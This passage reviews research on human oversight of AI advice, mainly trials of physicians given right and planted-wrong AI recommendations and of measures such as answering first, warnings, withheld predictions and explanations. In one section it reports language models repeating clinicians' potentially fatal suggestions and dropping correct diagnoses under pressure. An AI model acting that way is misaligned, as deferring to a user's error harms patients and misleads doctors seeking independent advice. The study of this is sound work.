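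Researchers have also tried to reduce aversion to algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments and found a small average benefit (an effect size of 0.23). Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55. They consider telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective to be among the most promising approaches.

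Neither approach helps an overseer tell whether a particular output is correct, so an experiment that measures only how often people accept the algorithm's advice cannot show whether their decisions improve.

### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined performance rather than preference. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

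On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. That figure may be inflated, because there were signs that studies showing such a benefit were more likely to be published. The combination did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People sorting bird images were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

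Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the arithmetic of overruling software. When the software is 73% accurate, overseers improve decisions only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The people judging hotel reviews could barely tell real ones from fake ones, and they did not reach that ratio.

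The results also depended on the type of task. When the task was to choose among fixed options, a person and an algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When the task was to create content such as text or images, they did better by 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Deciding whether to admit evidence or investigate a report of abuse is a choice among fixed options, so the result for creating content gives courts and agencies little reason to expect a benefit.

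All of these experiments appeared before July 2023, and the results varied with the type of AI and the year of publication. The average loss of 0.23 is therefore a poor estimate for current systems. The finding that relative skill matters seems more likely to hold, because it does not depend on a particular technology. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human involvement will lower accuracy in more decisions, unless people become better at choosing when to intervene.

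People may be able to learn to use algorithmic advice better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

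Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanations made no significant difference overall. Berger and colleagues found that the effect may depend on whether people also receive feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

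This seems to conflict with the 2015 experiments, in which feedback made people less likely to choose a model even though it was better. One possible explanation is that those participants had to choose between the model and a human before seeing the cases at stake, so they could not apply what they had learned about when the model failed. An overseer who sees each case and the software's output before deciding can apply such knowledge, if the failures follow a pattern and the institution eventually learns the correct answers.

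### What the laboratory leaves out

Most participants in the early experiments were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task once. Wrongly rejecting the model could lose them only a bonus of a few dollars or less, and they faced no lawsuits, no scrutiny from colleagues or supervisors, and no backlog of cases. Blame and workload can make real overseers more likely to follow the software, while professional confidence can make them less likely to, so the experiments do not show whether overseers defer more or less than participants did.

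Participants also knew little about the algorithm beyond a one- or two-sentence description. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, use the same tool call after call. Experiments that introduce an anonymous "algorithm" measure first impressions, which may matter most when an institution decides whether to adopt a system.

Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Many of the studies they pooled asked job applicants, patients or customers how fair or trustworthy an automated decision seemed. Those answers help show whether the public would accept an algorithm's role in a court or hospital, but not how often a judge or doctor would override it.

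People with professional training do not necessarily get different results from those without it. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose sample included doctors, students and online workers, found no significant difference between types of participant. However, a pooled comparison cannot show which wrong outputs a trained person would catch. Experiments can test this by giving doctors both right and wrong advice on cases in their own field.

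## Experiments with doctors given right and wrong AI advice

Researchers test whether doctors follow wrong AI advice by deliberately including errors in the advice on cases with known answers. They also check whether doctors fail to use good advice, by comparing doctors who can use an AI with the same AI working alone.

### Planted errors

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which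 group they came from.

The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The drop was probably about twice as large in the cases with flawed advice, because the average also includes three cases with sound advice. Physicians did not always copy the flawed advice, however. Those given the flawed set ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

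No group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the difference could come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. An older study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan did measure how clinicians performed alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in 13 US states reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 75.9% with a standard model's predictions. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it fell to 61.7%, which is 11.3 percentage points below their accuracy without AI.

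Regulators had suggested that explanations would help clinicians notice a model's errors. In Jabbour's 2023 study, adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy only to 63.9%, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the image areas behind its prediction.

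Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

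### Learning from outcomes

A doctor who misses one error might still notice a pattern of errors over many patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

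The classification was meaningless in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
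|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the label also limited what the physicians could learn. With the useless drug, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without it. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more effective. An overseer who acts on a wrong classification can end up with evidence that seems to confirm it.

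In the second experiment, physicians greatly overrated the useless drug even for patients the AI had called less sensitive, so the AI's label explains only part of the error. People commonly overrate a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The label's own effect was the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the classification may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and their training encourages them to respect established classifications. These reasons justify the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings of a drug whose results the physicians had just watched 60 times. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how closely they followed it.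 A hospital could therefore not identify the physicians most likely to follow the AI by asking whether they trusted AI.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues attributed their result to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue instead that the result reflects the ordinary effect of misinformation, which would lower doctors' scores whether or not it came from a machine.

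The trial cannot settle this, because both groups received AI advice. It would have needed a third group that got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Other experiments test this more directly, and they mostly support the objection. In the 2021 study *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made them less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public that did not present the classification as coming from an AI.

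However, the physicians in Qazi's trial had the means to detect the errors. They had the facts of each case and their usual reference sources, which conflicted with the AI's recommendation, whereas a doctor who receives a false blood result may have nothing to compare it with. Accepting the recommendation without a proper check would count as automation bias, even if the physicians would have trusted a colleague just as much. The scores do not show whether they skipped that check or examined the wrong diagnosis and found it convincing.

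The objection therefore refutes the idea that doctors are especially gullible about AI, but it does not make them a more reliable safeguard. Warnings about AI in particular will do little if doctors are just as easily misled by a colleague, so a different remedy may be needed. Software can still cause more harm than one mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals.

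### Good advice that goes unused

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the others had only the references. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 did not clearly save time either, as physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

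Some of the doctors may never have received good advice, so this result does not prove that they reject it. They had to prompt GPT-4 themselves, and may have done so less effectively than the researchers who tested it without doctors. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial aimed at improving the collaboration, notes that Goh and colleagues discussed poor prompting as an explanation. The CORA experiment on skin conditions removes this uncertainty because every physician saw the system's answer. They still rejected more than a third of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

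Later trials have found larger benefits for doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five cases with open-ended questions about what to do next. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 percentage points higher than those without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that offered suggestions while the physician was still interviewing the patient. According to the study, the benefit may depend on how advice fits into a doctor's reasoning as well as on how good the model is. The study also found signs of overreliance.

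The models have meanwhile improved faster than the doctors who use them. Arjun Manrai and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 74%. On questions about managing patients, it scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. The gap was smaller on 76 real emergency cases, where the model's diagnosis at triage was exact or very close 67.1% of the time and the physicians' 55.3%. Developers have since released much stronger models than o1.

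### When a physician reviews an AI's consultations

In the trials so far, doctors worked on the case themselves with an AI's help. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, gave the physician a role closer to a supervisor's. Google's g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a separate AI agent checks its replies for either. The system then writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician with at least five years' experience reads these alongside the full transcript and can edit them, approve them or arrange to speak to the patient directly.

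Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. One comparison group was made up of primary care physicians with less than five years' independent experience, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups conducted the same interviews as g-AMIE under the same restrictions and sent their notes for the same kind of review. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, diagnoses and plans above those of both groups. Decisions after review were also better when g-AMIE had prepared the case. But the reviewers' changes did not reliably improve g-AMIE's diagnoses, so the better decisions came more from its drafts than from the supervision.

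A likely reason is that the reviewers had little information that g-AMIE lacked. They worked from its transcript and could not see or examine the patient, so they had little chance of finding a fact like Meehl's broken leg. They could still look for omissions in g-AMIE's notes, one of which did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewing a case took less time than a full consultation had in earlier work. They also warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians' performance, because clinicians do not normally interview patients without advising them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to working this way.

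### The argument that supervision will make care worse

In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. In their view, once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who tries to correct it will usually make its decisions worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps a lot of it, by 2030.

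Three of the four authors have commercial interests in healthcare or AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care using AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he thinks it entirely possible that doctors will make an AI's decisions worse.

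These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, though they do not refute the argument. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the authors dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but the studies the authors rely on also used models that have since been replaced. Because the newer models are stronger, using the older ones probably biases the evidence against the authors' conclusion.

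#### Is AI alone better?

The trials strongly support this premise for written cases. In one test the article cites, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. Some of the comparisons are less fair to doctors. In one, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

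Robert Wachter, a physician whose book predicts that AI-aided doctors will provide the best care, accepts the premise for "a curated set of facts". In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the dispute is over whether an AI can get those facts from patients. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when lay people described the case than when it received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the lay people were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant might describe the worst headache of the patient's life as a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do.

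Emanuel and Baker-Butler also point to a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician who could read the AI's recommendations then saw the patient. On average, the physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than a written case, but it covers a narrow range of work. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the study looked at simple complaints in virtual urgent care and that the AI gave no answer about a fifth of the time. As in Goh's trial, the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have used them.

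John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects more broadly that some of the article's sources are only simulations and some contradict its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" because the studies did not take place in ordinary practice. Emanuel concedes in an interview that few of the studies did, and blames this partly on the lack of rules for approving autonomous care, paying for it and assigning liability (Southwick, *Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026).

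#### Does adding a doctor make it worse?

The evidence here is good for diagnosis from a fixed set of facts. In both Goh's trial and the CORA experiment, the AI alone did better than physicians using it, as Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results would predict. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the JAMA paper, teams of physicians and AI also did not outperform the AI alone. But failing to improve on the AI's results is different from making them worse, and the g-AMIE study supports only the weaker claim that physician review adds little to the diagnosis.

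The paper's main explanation is algorithm aversion, which it describes as strongest among experts. In the planted-error trials, physicians did the opposite and accepted advice they should have rejected. A doctor who accepted all of the AI's advice would be as accurate as the AI alone, so these trials do not show that supervision harms patients, only that it is a weak defence against the AI's mistakes. Both errors can occur together, because a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

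Emanuel told Southwick that when an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. The arithmetic supports this. In a yes/no decision, corrections would remove more errors than they introduce only if the doctor were more than 999 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

On hard cases, though, the systems in the article are far from 99.9% accurate. At o3's 60% accuracy, a yes/no decision would require a ratio of only 1.5. Diagnosis requires a higher ratio, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the doctor can supply the right one. If doctors supplied it 15.9% of the time, as the internists did overall, the ratio would rise to about 9. Doctors who are much weaker than the AI may therefore fail to improve its diagnoses even when it makes many mistakes. They could still help by recognising that a case is uncertain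 and ordering another test.

#### Does better performance mean better care?

The trials provide the least evidence on this premise. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, compares AI research with decades of efforts to improve hospitals, which often raised scores on measurable steps of care without making patients healthier. Ranji's example is a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI improved the written record of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that better performance on a task does not necessarily help patients, but it is not evidence that unaided doctors or supervised AI would do better.

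The American Medical Association denies that medicine consists of such tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not want this today, but their preference may change, and it does not settle which treatment would be safer. In September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Even this is a more modest proposal than autonomous care, because a patient who gets a second opinion can still keep their doctor.

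Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on Goh's trial, defend the role of doctors regardless of whether doctors or AI diagnose better. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that somebody must answer for the choice. They think a doctor is truly responsible only if he or she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. By that standard, a doctor who quickly approves an AI's plan does not provide the accountability that is supposed to justify having a doctor involved.

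### What a written case leaves out

In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which findings to include. A doctor in a clinic can notice that a patient is more breathless than they admit, or that a relative keeps answering for them. In Pain News Network's *Can AI Outperform Human Doctors?*, Manrai makes a similar point about the study of o1, which used only text. Leaving out such observations probably makes doctors look less useful than they are, because facts that the AI never received are the best reason to overrule it. Doctors lose some of this advantage if hospitals have them review AI consultations remotely.

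A written case also usually ends once the doctor answers. In practice, a doctor can order a test, see whether the treatment works and change course, so trial scores may overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion. But follow-up is a safeguard only if doctors learn from it. The physicians in Vinas's experiment saw each patient's outcome immediately and still did not learn to distrust a false classification. Real outcomes arrive later and are harder to interpret, and some patients never return.

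The experiments also differ from ordinary practice in how much time doctors have. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no waiting room or other patients to think about. An editorial published with Jabbour's study warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably worsen automation bias.

No patient is harmed if a participant in an experiment gets the diagnosis wrong. *Do as AI say* acknowledges that a web-based test cannot reproduce the risk of a real decision or the conversations in which doctors question each other's reasoning. In practice, a doctor might check the advice more carefully out of concern for the patient, or follow it for fear of a lawsuit.

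The AI advice in these experiments is also wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. In Qazi's trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. A doctor who uses a good system may see hundreds of correct answers in a row and have little reason to look closely at the next one.

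## Trials of ways to keep human review independent

Researchers have tested several ways of getting doctors and other professionals to check an algorithm's advice more carefully. Some change when the advice appears, or whether it appears at all. Others add warnings, explanations or reminders of who is responsible. A measure clearly helps if people reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, or accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice. If they accept more of both, or less of both, the effect on decisions depends on how often the algorithm is right.

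### Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 43 wrote down their own answers before pasting them into the system with the case. The other 27 consulted the system first. In both groups, the system gave its own analysis and could then show where this matched or differed from the physician's, with comments on each diagnosis.

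Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point gap between the two groups of physicians could be chance, since the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

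Answering before seeing the AI's analysis did not make physicians more accurate. The researchers planted no errors in the analysis, so the trial cannot show whether answering first helped physicians catch them. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12, so some physicians replaced better answers with worse ones.

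Both groups gained more than the physicians in Goh's earlier trial, who worked on the same cases with ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains to their customised system, because the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. But their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images. Some gave an answer before seeing an AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. The suggestion was wrong for two of each lay person's images and two or three of each physician's.

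Showing the AI's suggestion first made no significant difference to final accuracy, but it increased the share of participants who were right only on images where the AI was also right. Xu and colleagues call these participants deferential. Their share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant after adjustment, and by 19 points among physicians who also received a written explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), which describes the version published in *Nature Medicine*, Xu calls this a form of automation bias. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), reports that a possible remedy is to require users to give their own hypothesis before the AI suggests others.

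The measure of deference is crude because the physicians were right about only 11.5% of images without the AI. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the AI would get both of any two images wrong 78% of the time. The physicians' low accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong advice barely affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. More of the 320 medical students who did the same task were deferential, though they may also have been less able to diagnose the images unaided.

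The evidence that asking the human first improves accuracy is therefore weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. The practice is still useful because a recorded first opinion shows when the AI changed a decision. If the hospital later learns the correct diagnosis, it can check whether the change was for the better.

### When the AI follows the doctor

Asking doctors to answer first can also make the AI's answer less independent if the AI sees what they wrote. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases from their trial, in which the AI had been told to disregard the physician's answers and produce its own list of diagnoses. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

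*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's notes change the diagnoses that language models list, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone and then again with the notes. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of that gain was probably copying. When the notes omitted it, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

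Some of the notes also recommended next steps that could harm the patient, some of which expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. A doctor who asked GPT-4o for a second opinion might therefore have had their own mistake repeated as if it were independent advice, and such agreement is worth little by Goldman's test of independence.

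A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering. But when those versions of GPT-5 were wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, they switched to it only about 27% of the time.

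Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost diagnoses in all three models they tried and kept the benefit of good notes. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in most runs. This cut repetition of the potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. A simpler approach would be to record the doctor's opinion where the AI cannot access it, and compare it with the AI's answer only after both have answered.

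### Warning signals

The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different developers.

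Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. That is a substantial gain, but the total score combines cases with right and wrong advice, and half the advice in the trial was wrong. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 20% of wrong advice and an extra 5% of right advice. In yes/no decisions, accuracy would rise by 7.5 points if half the advice was wrong, but fall by 3.75 points if only a twentieth was. A warning that worked well in a trial could therefore lower accuracy at a hospital with a very accurate system.

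Physicians may also have used the traffic light to decide which recommendations to distrust, without examining the reasoning behind them. If so, they were deferring to three more algorithms. That could still help if the extra models detect errors that physicians miss. But errors that researchers plant in one model's advice may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes a model makes on its own in a hard case. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light will falsely reassure physicians. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

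### Withholding unreliable advice

An AI system can also withhold its least reliable predictions. In theory, this protects people from bad advice if they then decide as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in Jabbour's 2023 study, and the clinicians decided which, if any, of its three common causes to treat. They first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead.

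The table covers the decisions for which the system identified a potentially harmful prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI did not mention a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient did not have it, even though they had been required to confirm before starting that an omission did not mean this. Another possibility is that the diseases the AI did mention came to mind more easily. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so the result could be worse than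 the modest recovery in accuracy suggests.

Experience with decision-support software may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the AI withheld its prediction, compared with 13 points among the others. However, the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers had not designed the trial to compare the two groups.

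The test also favored the AI, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. In a real hospital, a system would have to estimate its own reliability, and would sometimes show a wrong prediction or hide a useful one.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people judge each piece of advice on its merits. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a single diagnosis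 with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more accurate than those given the brief answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The rates are given as ranges because they varied with whether the AI's explanation was correct.

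| Format of the advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five, counting only the first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw the brief answer, though they accepted more of the right ones. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format.

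Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

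In the study by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for a prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one. Physicians gained least from written explanations and most from the prediction alone, although this difference could be chance. In the CORA experiment, physicians likewise resisted little of the wrong advice that they thought a cited source supported.

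The two studies produced their explanations differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning as it worked toward a diagnosis. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and a second wrote a justification for it, even when the prediction was wrong. A justification written to fit an answer gives the reader little help in judging whether the answer is right. Step-by-step reasoning is also an imperfect guide, because it does not always reflect how a model reached its conclusion.

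### Reminders of responsibility

Hospitals often assume doctors will check advice more carefully if they are fully responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers if they disagreed with it. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third saw reminders of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group saw none of these messages.

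The physicians with full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. Accuracy fell to 49.6% with equal responsibility, though the drop could be due to chance. Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy to 71.7%, one of the largest gains in these trials.

Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. The rates were similar in these two groups, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. An institution that monitored only how often its staff followed the AI would therefore have seen little difference between the best arrangement and the worst. Liu and Wu do not separate correct advice from incorrect advice, so their results do not show whether the reminders helped physicians catch errors or accept good corrections.

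The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it, because each group had only 24 physicians and none of them faced real liability. Another reported result is hard to believe because it seems to imply that physicians submitted final diagnoses they were almost certain were wrong, which few would do. Liu and Wu measured the gap between physicians' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether each answer was right (1) or wrong (0). In the reminder group, the average gap was 0.04 and 28% of answers were wrong. If the researchers calculated the gap case by case, as their definition implies, average confidence in the wrong answers could have been no higher than about 0.14.

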